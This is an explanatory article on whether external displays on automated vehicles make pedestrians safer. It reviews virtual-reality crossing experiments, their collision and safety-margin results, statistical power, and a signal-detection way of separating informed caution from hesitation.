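# Do external displays on automated vehicles make pedestrians safer, or does the extra mental load cancel the benefit?

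## How pedestrians decide to cross and what an external display adds

An automated vehicle (AV) drives itself, so no driver can make eye contact with a pedestrian at the kerb or wave them across. As a substitute, carmakers and researchers have proposed external displays, also called external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs), which use lights, text, symbols or projections to show people outside whether the vehicle will stop. Interest dates from 2015 and 2016, when carmakers presented concept cars with light strips, written messages and images projected on the ground (de Winter and Dodou, *External human–machine interfaces*, 2022). *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classifies 70 designs that existed by mid-2019.

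Researchers still disagree about whether any of these designs makes pedestrians safer. People already know how to decide when to cross without a display, so a display's value depends on what it changes about that decision.

### Judging a gap

On a road without traffic lights, a pedestrian can safely cross between two approaching vehicles if they can clear the lane before the second one arrives. To decide whether to cross, pedestrians compare the time they need with the time available. They can't measure either directly, so they rely on movement cues (the vehicle's distance, speed and braking). Traffic researchers call this decision gap acceptance. *Wait or cross?* (2026), which deals with crossings in front of automated truck platoons, uses "critical gap" for a time gap too short for a pedestrian to attempt. The critical gap varies with age, luggage, waiting time, weather and many other factors.

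Wang, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making*, built a computer model of the decision to cross and tested it on a 2019 experiment by Giles and colleagues. Twenty people wearing virtual-reality headsets stood at a zebra crossing and pressed a button when they felt safe to cross in front of a car approaching at 25 or 50 km/h. The model reproduced several patterns from earlier experiments. Pedestrians accept a gap more often when the vehicle is further away in time and, at an equal time, when it is moving faster. A car 4.6 s away is 32 m off at 25 km/h but 64 m off at 50 km/h, and the extra distance makes the faster car look safer. The usual explanation is looming, the growth of the vehicle's image in the eye, which is slow at long range. Wang and colleagues argue that this preference, which some researchers call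 a bias, may be a reasonable adaptation to imprecise perception of distance and speed.

Speed has the opposite effect once a vehicle brakes. A slow vehicle close to the crossing looks like it is yielding, and pedestrians cross more readily when it stops well short of them. The size of the vehicle's image is a poor guide in this situation. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that pedestrians in front of a yielding vehicle need timing information to estimate whether it can stop soon enough.

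Pedestrians also keep deciding after they leave the kerb. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) list behaviours that a single yes-or-no choice leaves out: people slow down and hesitate before they commit, accept shorter gaps after a long wait, turn back after a first step, and run or step back when a vehicle comes too close. Their simulated pedestrian therefore makes a new decision every 0.3 s, and each change of movement takes another 0.35 s on average to begin.

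### What disappears with the driver

None of these cues requires a driver. An AV lacks a driver's eye contact, nods and waves, but drivers seem to use those less than people suppose. In late 2017, observers recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020, *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today’s traffic*). About 4% of drivers made a hand gesture, and fewer than 1% of vehicles honked or flashed their lights. Pedestrians questioned afterwards mostly said they had relied on speed and distance, although 27% reported eye contact from the driver. The observers could not check that figure because they had dropped eye contact from their protocol after pilot sessions showed that they could not identify it with certainty.

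Pedestrians often cannot make eye contact with drivers. AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, showed people photographs of a car at distances from 5 to 30 m in nine kinds of light. At 15 m, over 90% could not tell where the driver was looking, and at 30 m, over 90% could not see the driver at all. Yet 66% had said that they try to make eye contact when they cross. A photograph on a home computer shows less detail than a pedestrian would see on the street, so the exact distances are uncertain. But there is little doubt that at ordinary city speeds, a pedestrian has usually decided whether to cross before the driver's face becomes visible.

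Pedestrians' reliance on movement cues weakens the case for a display but doesn't rule one out. Lee and colleagues observed roads with a 50 km/h limit, and they caution that gestures may matter more at low speeds, at short range, or when each side is waiting for the other to go. De Winter and Dodou add that unclear movement cues play a part in a large share of today's pedestrian accidents. If so, the fact that pedestrians rely on these cues doesn't prove that the cues are good enough.

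### Kinds of display

The most common design is a light band, a strip of LEDs across the front of the vehicle. In *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 38 publications in which 21 dealt with lights, 11 with text and 10 with icons. A band signals by colour or pattern. In *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an experiment at the University of Minho in Portugal, a steady cyan band meant that the AV was yielding and a flashing one meant that it was not.

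Text displays put words on the windscreen, grille or bumper. Symbols include a walking figure, a raised hand and, on a concept car from the Swedish company Semcon, a smile that appears on the grille when the vehicle yields. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in *eHMI*, describe that car and Nissan's IDS concept, which displays messages on the windscreen. A projected crosswalk is a set of bars that the vehicle shines onto the road ahead.

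Each type of display has drawbacks. Pedestrians who know the language understand text immediately, but they have to look straight at it, and it is hard to use at a distance. A light band is noticeable from further away, but pedestrians have to learn what it means. Designers like cyan because it has no established meaning in traffic, but some shades can be mistaken for green. Dey and colleagues found no consensus on which type of display works best.

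A more consequential choice is whose action the message describes. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces*, set out the distinction. An egocentric message addresses the pedestrian and calls for an action: "Walk", "Don't walk", a walking figure. An allocentric message describes the vehicle: "Braking", "Driving", a give-way icon. The pedestrian then has to work out what the vehicle's action means for their own. By this definition a projected crosswalk is egocentric, since it invites the pedestrian over. A plain green lamp on the bumper could be either, because green might mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car will. (Not every author uses the terms this way round; Xiao and colleagues swap them.)

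In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, 103 students looked at a photograph of a car with a message on its bumper and answered whether they could cross. In two-thirds of the trials they also had to hold two or five digits in memory. The students rated egocentric messages, which address the pedestrian, as clearer than "Braking" and answered faster to them. "Go" and "Stop" could describe either the car's action or the pedestrian's, and most students took them as instructions to themselves. In an earlier experiment by Fridman and colleagues in 2019, however, most participants took "Stop" to mean that the car was stopping and that they could cross. The same word can therefore be read as permission to cross or as an instruction to wait. Because a still photograph has no movement cues, the experiment by Eisma and colleagues measured how well people understood the words and could not show whether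 they crossed more safely.

Despite these results, 2018 guidance from the International Organization for Standardization and many human-factors experts advise against egocentric messages. "Walk" may be right for the person in front of the AV but wrong for someone else who sees it. The message also applies only to the vehicle displaying it, and a human-driven car may be approaching in the next lane. If a pedestrian obeys the message and gets hurt, the manufacturer may face a legal claim.

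### How experiments measure a crossing

Most of the experiments report some of the following five measures.

- A virtual collision is contact between the simulated vehicle and the participant. The Minho researchers divide the number of collisions by the number of crossings that participants attempted.
- The share of gaps accepted is the number of crossings divided by the number of opportunities, usually for non-yielding vehicles only.
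- Crossing initiation time is the delay between a gap opening and the pedestrian starting to cross. In the Minho experiment the clock starts when the rear of the first vehicle has passed. In the data that Wang and colleagues used in 2024 it starts with the trial, so the two sets of times are not comparable.
- The safety margin is the time left between the pedestrian clearing the vehicle's path and the vehicle arriving.
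- Post-encroachment time (PET) is nearly the same quantity, and *Wait or cross?* treats the two as one. If T1 is the moment at which the pedestrian leaves the conflict area and T2 the moment at which the vehicle reaches it, then

PET = T2 − T1

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, count a PET below 1.5 s as a serious conflict. They take this threshold from earlier road safety research, which found that conflicts correlate most strongly with actual crashes at that value.

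These measures can disagree because they do not all cover the same people. A safety margin can be calculated only for a completed crossing. The Minho researchers had to exclude seven of their 41 participants from that analysis because six never tried to cross ahead of the vehicle and one had a collision. The average therefore leaves out the most cautious pedestrians. Collision rates per crossing can also mislead. If a display halves the number of crossings without changing that rate, half as many people are hit, but the unchanged rate does not reflect the benefit.

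### An illustration: what 0.4 seconds can do

The following figures are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. A lane is 3 m wide, a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, and a non-yielding vehicle will arrive 3 s after the gap opens. Walking across takes 3 ÷ 1.4 = 2.14 s. The pedestrian starts 0.5 s after the gap opens, which is about what the decision interval and motor delay in the 2026 model by Wang and colleagues would give. This leaves a margin of 3 − 0.5 − 2.14 = 0.36 s. If the pedestrian spends a further 0.4 s reading a display before setting off, the margin becomes 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.04 s, and the vehicle arrives before the pedestrian has finished crossing.

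| What the pedestrian does | Time gap | Start delay | Clear of the lane after | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses without reading | 3 s | 0.5 s | 2.64 s | 0.36 s |
| Reads, then crosses | 3 s | 0.9 s | 3.04 s | −0.04 s (collision) |
| Reads, then crosses | 4 s | 0.9 s | 3.04 s | 0.96 s |
| Reads, then refuses the gap | 3 s | none | never enters | no risk, only a longer wait |

The 0.4 s of reading time has opposite effects in the second and fourth rows. It is worthwhile if the message persuades the pedestrian to stay on the kerb, but it causes the collision if the pedestrian judges the gap when it opens, reads the message, and then walks into what is left of the gap. The outcome depends largely on whether people look at the vehicle again after looking at the message.

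Even without a display, this crossing is a near miss. A vehicle at 50 km/h covers 5 m in 0.36 s, and the margin is far below the 1.5 s threshold. To keep the margin above that threshold, this pedestrian would need a gap of about 4.1 s without reading the display and 4.5 s when reading it. The result also depends on walking speed. Someone who walks at 1.8 m/s could read for 0.4 s and still get across with more than 0.4 s to spare. If the vehicle is yielding, a late start only delays the pedestrian.

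### Two hypotheses

The argument for displays is that an AV plans its braking before it brakes, and a display can show that plan before the vehicle's movement changes. Pedestrians then no longer have to guess during the seconds when a vehicle that will stop looks just like one that will not. For this reason, the Minho researchers expected displays to reduce uncertainty and speed up decisions. If so, pedestrians should reject more gaps in front of non-yielding vehicles and set off earlier in front of yielding ones.

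The size of that head start depends on when the display comes on. In the Minho experiment, it lit up when the AV was 35 m away, and a yielding AV began to brake at 25 m. The AV covers those 10 m in about 1 s at 35 km/h and 0.7 s at 50 km/h. The practical lead is somewhat longer because people need a moment to notice braking, but a reading time of 0.4 s still uses up a good part of it. Once pedestrians notice the braking, the display adds little. Xiao and colleagues found that the features of a light display mattered mainly while the vehicle held its speed, and that the vehicle's movement dominated once it slowed down.

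The opposing hypothesis is that a display takes up some of a pedestrian's limited attention and raises mental workload, so the pedestrian starts crossing later or misses something in the traffic. Researchers usually measure this workload with a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX. Ye and colleagues base the hypothesis on cognitive load theory, which holds that working memory can handle only so much at once. A pedestrian already has to follow distance, speed and braking, perhaps for more than one vehicle, and a display adds a message to find, read and interpret. The concern grows with the number of displays. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists higher cognitive load and contradictory signals as risks in complex traffic.

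Both hypotheses can be true of the same display, because a message may take attention to read and still help the pedestrian overall. The balance could well differ between one AV on an empty road and several on a busy one. Neither hypothesis covers the danger that a pedestrian may read the message without effort and then trust it too much.

### Why the tests use virtual reality

Researchers cannot risk hitting volunteers with real cars to find out who misjudges a gap. They also need each participant to meet the same vehicle at the same speed repeatedly, with and without a display. In the Minho experiment, 41 people each completed 144 trials, 5,904 in all, at four speeds and three time gaps, which would be hard to arrange on a road. Some experiments do use real vehicles, but de Winter and Dodou found that these mostly took place in car parks, on test tracks and in other simple settings.

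Virtual reality comes in two main forms. A headset puts a screen in front of each eye. Some models also record where the wearer is looking, and Ye and colleagues used this to measure attention to each vehicle. A CAVE is a room with images projected on its walls, where participants can see their own bodies and walk. Headset experiments often replace walking with a button press. Giles and colleagues did this in their 2019 experiment to keep differences in people's physical ability from affecting the measured decision.

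Participants in the Minho headset experiment pressed a button to cross, so whether a collision occurred depended partly on the walking speed the researchers assigned. They used 1.38 m/s in front of the slowest vehicles and 1.82 m/s in front of the fastest, because participants in their earlier CAVE experiment had walked faster when the vehicle was faster. After pressing the button, participants could not run or step back as people do on a street, so some of the virtual collisions might have been near misses in reality. Safety margins were larger at higher vehicle speeds in the headset experiment but smaller in the CAVE, which the researchers attributed to the fixed walking speeds. When the display signalled that the AV would not stop, people crossed more often in the CAVE but less often in the headset experiment. The design of the lights had also changed between the two experiments, so the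 equipment may not fully explain this difference.

Participants also know that no car can hurt them. To discourage careless button presses, the Minho team played a crash sound after each collision and occasionally sent a very fast vehicle through the scene. De Winter and Dodou note that most experiments include few visual or mental distractions and usually pair one pedestrian with one AV. This is a serious limitation for testing the hypothesis about attention, because a participant with nothing else to watch has attention to spare for a display.

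## Collisions and safety margins with and without a display

The most direct test of whether a display makes pedestrians safer is to count collisions with it on and off, but few researchers do this. Most experiments measure how soon people cross, how safe they feel or how well they understand the message, and those that count collisions tend to be small. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, recorded collisions among 30 participants. In *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, 26 participants had either no collision or just one in nine trials.

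Two experiments at the University of Minho and one at Delft University of Technology give enough detail to compare results with and without a display. All three found that the display changed what pedestrians did, but none found a significant change in collisions.

### Fewer crossings in front of non-yielding vehicles

In the Minho headset experiment, published in January 2026 as *Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles*, two vehicles approached in single file on a one-way street. The first represented an ordinary car with a driver and the second an AV. The 41 participants, aged 23 to 48, could cross the three-metre lane between the two vehicles or stay where they were. The vehicles travelled at 35, 40, 45 or 50 km/h with a time gap of 2, 3 or 4 s. The AV braked and stopped 5 m short of the crossing in half the trials and kept its speed in the other half. The light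 band stayed dark in half of the braking trials and half of the constant-speed trials. Each participant completed all 48 combinations of these conditions three times, for a total of 5,904 trials.

When the AV was not going to stop, people crossed less often if the band was flashing. They crossed in 580 of 1,476 trials (39%) without the display and 516 of 1,476 (35%) with it. These counts come from multiplying each published crossing rate by the 123 trials behind it. After adjustment for speed, time gap and differences between participants, the display cut the odds of crossing by 43% (p < 0.001).

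Even so, the overall figures understate the display's influence, because in many trials the band was still dark when people decided. It came on when the AV was 35 m away. With a 4 s gap, the AV was between 39 and 56 m away when the gap opened, and those who crossed pressed the button an average of about 0.4 s after that. At 50 km/h, the band lit up 1.5 s after the gap opened. With a 3 s gap, the band was already on when the gap opened at 35 and 40 km/h, but not at the two higher speeds. The following counts group the trials by the AV's position.

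| AV's distance when the gap opened | Trials per condition | Crossings, display off | Crossings, display on | Collisions, display off | Collisions, display on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 m (all 2 s gaps; 3 s gaps at 35 and 40 km/h) | 738 | 139 | 86 | 8 | 4 |
| Over 35 m (3 s gaps at 45 and 50 km/h; all 4 s gaps) | 738 | 441 | 430 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 1,476 | 580 | 516 | 8 | 5 |

Crossings fell by 38% where the band was already flashing as the gap opened and hardly changed elsewhere. The researchers give the same explanation for the pattern at 3 s gaps, although their statistical model showed no significant interaction between the display and either speed or time gap. The split is therefore a plausible but untested reading of the data. Participants still crossed in 12% of the trials in which the band was flashing from the start of the gap.

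### Thirteen collisions

Only 13 of the 1,096 crossings in front of non-yielding vehicles ended in a collision. Eight occurred without the display (1.4% of those crossings) and five with it (1.0%). If the display had no effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance more than half the time.

Oddly, the statistical model gives the opposite result, with the odds of a collision 25% higher when the display is on (p = 0.73). The researchers mention this as a possible sign of greater risk. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from a reduction of about two-thirds to a 4.6-fold increase, which is too wide to support a warning about displays.

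The model and the raw counts give different results because of the gaps people chose to cross in. Eleven of the 13 collisions happened at 2 s gaps. Without the display, participants attempted 44 of these gaps and had seven collisions (16%). With it, they attempted 24 and had four (17%), so the risk once someone had stepped out was about the same. The model compares crossings at the same gap length, so it leaves out the display's main effect, that people attempted the most dangerous gap less often. Across all 2 s gaps, including those where people stayed on the kerb, the chance of being hit was 7 in 492 without the display and 4 in 492 with it. This comparison matters more for safety than the risk per attempted crossing, but both rest on the same 11 collisions.

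The researchers could measure safety margins much more precisely. For completed crossings, the display shortened the average margin by 0.003 s, with a confidence interval from 0.03 s shorter to 0.02 s longer. The researchers suggest that participants may have been slightly overconfident in reading the display, but the difference is practically negligible, since an AV at 50 km/h covers only 4 cm in 0.003 s.

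The "not yielding" signal made people cross less often but did not delay those who did cross. According to the article's abstract, participants delayed crossing when the AV signalled that it would not stop, but the modelled difference in crossing initiation time was only 0.009 s (p = 0.86).

This is weak evidence that reading a display causes no delay, because few trials required participants to use part of the gap to read, which is when a delay would do harm. At 2 s gaps, the band had been on for between 0.5 and 1.6 s before the first vehicle cleared the way, so participants could read it while they waited. At 4 s gaps, most of those who crossed had pressed the button before the band came on.

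### An earlier start in front of yielding vehicles

When the AV was going to stop, every participant crossed in every trial. When a steady band announced the stop, they set off about 0.5 s earlier on average. The difference was largest at short gaps. At 35 km/h and a 2 s gap, the average initiation time fell from 1.74 to 0.92 s, whereas at 50 km/h and a 4 s gap it fell only from 1.54 to 1.48 s. The share who crossed before the AV had stopped completely rose slightly, from 92.5% to 94.1%.

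Most of this effect appeared while the AV was between 25 and 15 m away, after it had begun to brake. Beyond 30 m, the display did not lead people to cross earlier. Reassuringly, this suggests that participants waited for some movement cues before acting on the message. However, they also made little use of the advance notice from the display, which lit up 10 m before braking began.

The earlier start saved time but could not prevent any collisions, because the AV stopped whether or not anyone had read the message. Participants did not report feeling safer either. They rated their comfort in front of an AV at 3.2 out of 5, which the researchers call neutral. When asked an open-ended question about what mattered most in deciding to cross, 19 participants mentioned vehicle speed and five mentioned the display.

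### What the button press leaves out

After the button press, the software moved participants across at a set speed. The published averages imply that they had to cover about 2.3 m to clear the AV's path. Their margin was therefore

margin = time gap − initiation time − (2.3 m ÷ assigned walking speed)

Participants crossed at an assigned 1.38 m/s when vehicles travelled at 35 km/h, so they needed about 1.67 s to clear the path. In a 2 s gap, anyone who pressed the button more than 0.33 s after the gap opened would be hit. When vehicles travelled at 50 km/h, the assigned crossing speed was 1.82 m/s, so clearing the path took 1.26 s and left 0.74 s to press the button. This extra time largely explains why six of the 14 people who attempted a 2 s gap at 35 km/h without a display had a collision, while none of the 18 attempts at 50 km/h, with or without a display, ended in one. The difference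 in collisions between the two vehicle speeds therefore doesn't show that faster vehicles are safer.

Experiments that use a button and an assigned walking speed also can't measure whether a display changes how people walk. In *Modeling Pedestrian Crossing Behavior* (2024), participants walked more slowly when the display was on (p < 0.001), perhaps because they felt less need to hurry. Walking more slowly keeps them in the vehicle's path for longer. This effect may not be general, because in the earlier Minho experiment, where participants also walked, the display changed their speed by less than 0.02 m/s.

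When the virtual AV was not yielding, it kept its speed even if a participant was directly in front of it. A real AV would normally try to brake, so the collision rates do not estimate rates on real roads, though they can still show which condition produces more conflicts. The display also never gave a false message, and the researchers had explained both signals in advance. Participants could therefore trust the display without checking the AV's movement and suffer no consequences.

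### Why the earlier Minho experiment pointed the other way

The headset experiment was partly a follow-up to *Analysis of the Interaction between Humans and Autonomous Vehicles* (Almeida, Sousa and colleagues, 2024), in which the same team tested a light display in a CAVE, where people walked across the virtual road. The earlier analysis covers 3,300 trials with a non-yielding AV, in which 31 participants crossed 1,016 times. Neither experiment could detect a difference in collisions, but their results differ on whether a "not yielding" signal discourages people from crossing.

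| Effect of the "not yielding" signal | CAVE experiment (2024) | Headset experiment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of crossing | 27% higher (p = 0.028) | 43% lower (p < 0.001) |
| Odds of a collision per crossing | 4% lower (p = 0.96) | 25% higher (p = 0.73) |
| Average safety margin | 0.042 s longer (p < 0.001) | 0.003 s shorter (p = 0.82) |

The reversal in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, because the confidence intervals are far apart. The researchers suggest that the headset was more realistic than the CAVE and made people more attentive and aware of risk. Two other experiments cast doubt on this explanation. *Road crossing behaviors of pedestrians in two different virtual reality environments* (Ahmad and Cameirão, 2021) compared the same two kinds of equipment and found that people in headsets had significantly more collisions, which is hard to reconcile with greater caution.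 Both groups reported a strong sense of being present in the scene, with no significant difference between them.

The button is not an obvious explanation either. Soares, Pereira and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on the two Minho display experiments, compared methods of running virtual crossing experiments and found that the choice of method did not significantly affect people's decisions. Their result gives no reason to expect a reversal, though it doesn't prove that the methods are equivalent.

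Other changes between the two experiments seem more promising as explanations. One is the colour of the light, which the team switched to cyan for the headset experiment, partly to avoid the confusion associated with the earlier colours. Some people in the CAVE might have mistaken a warning for an invitation to cross.

Haste is another possible explanation. Both scenarios in the CAVE made participants feel rushed, and in the second, Almeida and colleagues also offered a reward for crossing promptly. The reward made people cross more often, especially in front of faster vehicles. People in a hurry may use a "not yielding" signal differently from people with time to spare. A pedestrian who knows the AV will keep its speed has no reason to wait and see whether it slows down, so they either cross at once or let it pass. That would fit both the extra crossings and the slightly larger margins,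 but neither experiment tested it.

The gaps may also have differed between the two experiments. In the CAVE, people were much less willing to cross in front of faster vehicles, and their margins were 1.1 s shorter at 50 km/h than at 35 km/h. In the headset experiment, higher speeds made crossing somewhat more likely and lengthened margins by 0.4 s. The researchers attribute the opposite trends in margins to the assigned walking speeds, but these cannot explain the difference in direction because people in the CAVE also walked faster in front of faster vehicles. A simpler explanation is that faster vehicles left less time to cross in the CAVE, while the headset experiment held the time gap constant. This is consistent with the 2024 model, which includes vehicle speed but no term for the time gap, although the team describes the conditions in the two experiments as matching.

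The light, the incentive, the equipment and possibly the gaps all differed between the two experiments, so the results can't show which of them reversed the effect. At a minimum, the reversal means that a "not yielding" signal does not reliably keep people on the kerb.

The increase in safety margin in the CAVE is also small, despite its low p-value. An AV at 50 km/h travels 0.6 m in the extra 0.042 s. That distance could separate a hit from a miss in a very close call, but the added time is a small fraction of the 1.5 s that researchers use as the threshold for a serious conflict.

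### One second to react

The Minho participants stood on the kerb and could wait as long as they liked. Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2022), in *Get Out of The Way!*, tested whether a display can still help once a pedestrian is already in a vehicle's path. At Delft, they put two people into the same virtual world. One wore a headset and a motion suit and walked over a crosswalk, while the other steered a car towards the pedestrian. Each of the twenty pairs completed six trials with the display, six without it and eight filler trials in which an automated car stopped.

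The experiment included two kinds of near-collision. In the first, the car came round a corner while a building and a parked car blocked the view. In the second, it overtook a truck that had stopped at the crosswalk. A light told the pedestrian when to start walking, timed so that the pedestrian and the car would probably meet. The car moved at a fixed 30 km/h and the driver could not brake. When it was 8 or 9 m away, the display on its front showed a walking figure with arrows pointing left or right, which left the pedestrian about one second to get out of the way.

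With the display, the share of pedestrians who were stepping backwards as the car passed rose from 5% to 21% in the corner scenario and from 18% to 47% in the truck scenario, both statistically significant increases. In the truck scenario, pedestrians also said they understood better what the car was about to do. Collision rates did not differ significantly. The researchers defined a collision as coming within 1 m of the centre of the car. In the corner scenario, collisions occurred in 2% of trials with the display and none without it. In the truck scenario, they occurred in 5% with the display and 7% without it. Reliably detecting a fall from 7% to 5% would take about 2,200 trials per condition, and Bazilinskyy and colleagues had fewer than 60.

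How the display failed is more informative than the collision rates. Pedestrians did not notice the display in 23% of the trials in which it was on, and they reported following its advice in only 53% of these trials, although the researchers had shown it to them beforehand and told them to follow the arrows. In the corner scenario, the arrows pointed the wrong way in 28 of 57 trials because drivers swung wide out of the corner and triggered the wrong signal before they chose which way to swerve. Some pedestrians stepped back while the car was passing behind them, which brought them closer to danger.

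Bazilinskyy and colleagues expect the same principles to apply to automated driving and automatic emergency steering. That seems reasonable for the pedestrian's response, since who or what is steering should have little effect on whether someone notices arrows at 8 m and can act on them within a second. The researchers expect people on real roads to overlook such a display even more often, because a near miss drastically narrows attention.

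The driver's half of the experiment applies less well to AVs. The collision rates depended on how 20 students steered a car with no brakes, and drivers avoided the pedestrian in most trials whatever the display showed. An AV could brake, and it might detect the conflict early enough to give more than one second's warning. It could also link the arrows to its planned path, which would remove the main cause of the wrong signals in the corner scenario. The arrows could still be wrong if the AV changed its plan at the last moment.

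### How many crossings a test needs

All three experiments had too few collisions to detect anything but a very large effect. The size of the problem is easy to calculate. Suppose that 2% of crossings end in a collision without a display and that the display halves this to 1%. The usual formula for the number of crossings needed in each condition is

n = [z₁ √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

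Here p₁ is 0.02, p₂ is 0.01 and p̄ is their average, 0.015. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a significance level of 5%. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for a power of 80%, meaning that the experiment has a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Filling in the numbers gives

n = (0.337 + 0.145)² ÷ 0.01² ≈ 2,300

The experimenters would therefore need about 2,300 crossings with the display and 2,300 without it. The Minho headset experiment had 516 with the display and 580 without. With 550 crossings in each condition, the chance of detecting even a halving of collisions is about 28%.

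These figures assume that every crossing is independent of the others, which is not true when the same person crosses many times. A reckless participant will have several collisions and a careful one will have none, so extra trials with the same people add less information than trials with new people. If one group sees the display and another group does not, researchers correct for this by multiplying n by

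1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of crossings per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's crossings. As an illustration, with 16 crossings per person and a modest ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.75. The requirement rises to about 4,100 crossings from more than 250 people in each group. Both Minho experiments had each person cross with and without the display, which recovers part of this loss because everyone serves as their own comparison. How much it recovers depends on whether the display affects everyone in a similar way.

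In the CAVE experiment's statistical model, differences between people account for 98.7% of the variation in collisions that speed, reward and display do not explain. This suggests that a few participants had most of the collisions, but the figure is on the model's own scale and cannot be used as ρ in the formula above. The headset experiment produced too few collisions for a model that includes differences between participants, so the researchers treated all crossings as independent. This makes that experiment's confidence interval for collisions only approximate.

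Safety margins avoid some of these problems because every completed crossing provides a measurement. The headset experiment estimated the effect on the average margin to within about 0.03 s, but with roughly the same number of crossings, its collision results were consistent with either a large fall or a large rise. However, the average margin can stay the same while the rare, very short margins become more or less common. Counting collisions per opportunity to cross, as in the 7 in 492 and 4 in 492 above, includes people who waited but requires even larger samples because the rates are lower.

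The same pattern appears on busier roads. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), one display made people wait longer and watch the nearer vehicle longer, but it did not significantly improve either of two safety measures. Changes in behaviour show up in almost every trial, so researchers can detect them with far fewer trials than they would need to detect a change in how often people get hurt.

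The headset experiment, which found no significant difference in collisions, makes it unlikely that its display multiplied the odds of a collision per crossing by more than about five, at least for young and middle-aged adults who had learned the signals and faced a single AV. It can't exclude a two-thirds reduction in those odds, and it doesn't support the claim that mental workload cancels a display's benefit. To show that a display makes no difference, researchers would have to decide beforehand what change in collisions is too small to matter, then run enough crossings to rule out anything larger.

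## Telling informed caution from hesitation

Pedestrians who stay on the kerb avoid a danger if the AV drives past, but only lose time if it stops for them. Both kinds of waiting raise the average wait and lower the crossing rate, so neither figure shows whether a display helped. The longer wait in the automated-truck experiment, for example, could mean that people were better informed or that they waited unnecessarily. To find out, researchers have to analyse yielding and non-yielding vehicles separately.

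### Four outcomes

| | The pedestrian crosses | The pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is yielding | Safe crossing | Needless wait |
| The vehicle is not yielding | Dangerous crossing | Justified wait |

Pedestrians show informed caution if a display leads them to wait when they would otherwise have crossed dangerously, and they still cross when it is safe. They show hesitation if it leads them to wait when they would otherwise have crossed safely, and over-reliance if it leads them to cross dangerously when they would otherwise have waited.

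Two rates describe all four outcomes. H is the share of yielding vehicles that people cross in front of, and F is the same share for non-yielding vehicles. Psychologists analyse such pairs of rates with signal detection theory, which deals with decisions based on uncertain evidence.

The theory assumes that each approaching vehicle gives the pedestrian an impression of how safe it is to cross. Yielding vehicles look safer on average, but the impressions overlap, especially before any braking. The pedestrian crosses if the impression is above some personal threshold. Behaviour therefore depends on how far apart the two sets of impressions lie and on where the threshold is. Two formulas estimate these from H and F:

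d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of vehicle apart. It is zero if they cross equally often in front of both. The second, c, is higher when people are more reluctant to cross.

Suppose that without a display, people cross in front of 40% of yielding vehicles and 10% of non-yielding ones. Then z(H) is −0.25 and z(F) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.03 and a c of 0.77. The table compares this case with three displays. All the crossing rates are invented. The last two columns show the overall crossing rate a researcher would see without separating yielding from non-yielding vehicles.

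| Invented case | H | F | d′ | c | Overall rate if half the vehicles yield | Overall rate if one in eight yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 25.0% | 13.8% |
| Informed caution | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Hesitation | 25% | 4% | 1.08 | 1.21 | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The overall crossing rate is misleading. If half the vehicles yield, informed caution and over-reliance produce almost the same rate, although over-reliance leads to four times as many dangerous crossings. Informed caution also raises the overall rate if half the vehicles yield but slightly lowers it if only one in eight does, even though people's behaviour towards each kind of vehicle is the same in both cases.

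Telling informed caution from hesitation requires results for both yielding and non-yielding vehicles. The hesitation display hardly changes d′, so people are no better at recognising which vehicles will stop, only more reluctant to cross. It is still the best of the three displays on non-yielding vehicles alone, with dangerous crossings down from 10% to 4%, but people lose 15 safe crossings for every 100 yielding vehicles. They therefore spend more time waiting, which could bring some of the risk back, since people accept shorter gaps after a long wait. The over-reliance display looks like a success on yielding vehicles alone because safe crossings rise from 40% to 60%.

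A fall in c is not necessarily a bad sign. Pedestrians have good reason to lean towards waiting, because a needless wait wastes only a few seconds and a dangerous crossing may kill them. But if they become better at telling the vehicles apart, they can safely be less reluctant to cross. Under informed caution, c falls from 0.77 to 0.56 while the share of dangerous crossings halves.

### Applying the measures to real crossings

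Crossing in front of a non-yielding vehicle is often reasonable when the gap is 4 s, and almost all the collisions in the Minho headset experiment happened at 2 s gaps. Researchers should therefore calculate F separately for each gap length, or at least for the gaps that are too short.

Yielding vehicles pose the opposite problem: if a vehicle stops and stays there, everyone eventually crosses, so H reaches 100% and z(H) becomes infinite. A deadline avoids this, for instance by counting only people who set off before the vehicle has stopped. By that standard, the Minho headset rates (92.5% and 39% without the display, 94.1% and 35% with it) give a d′ of 1.71 without the display and 1.95 with it, while c stays at about −0.6. This is a small shift toward informed caution. The negative c does not indicate recklessness, because many of the gaps were long enough to cross safely.

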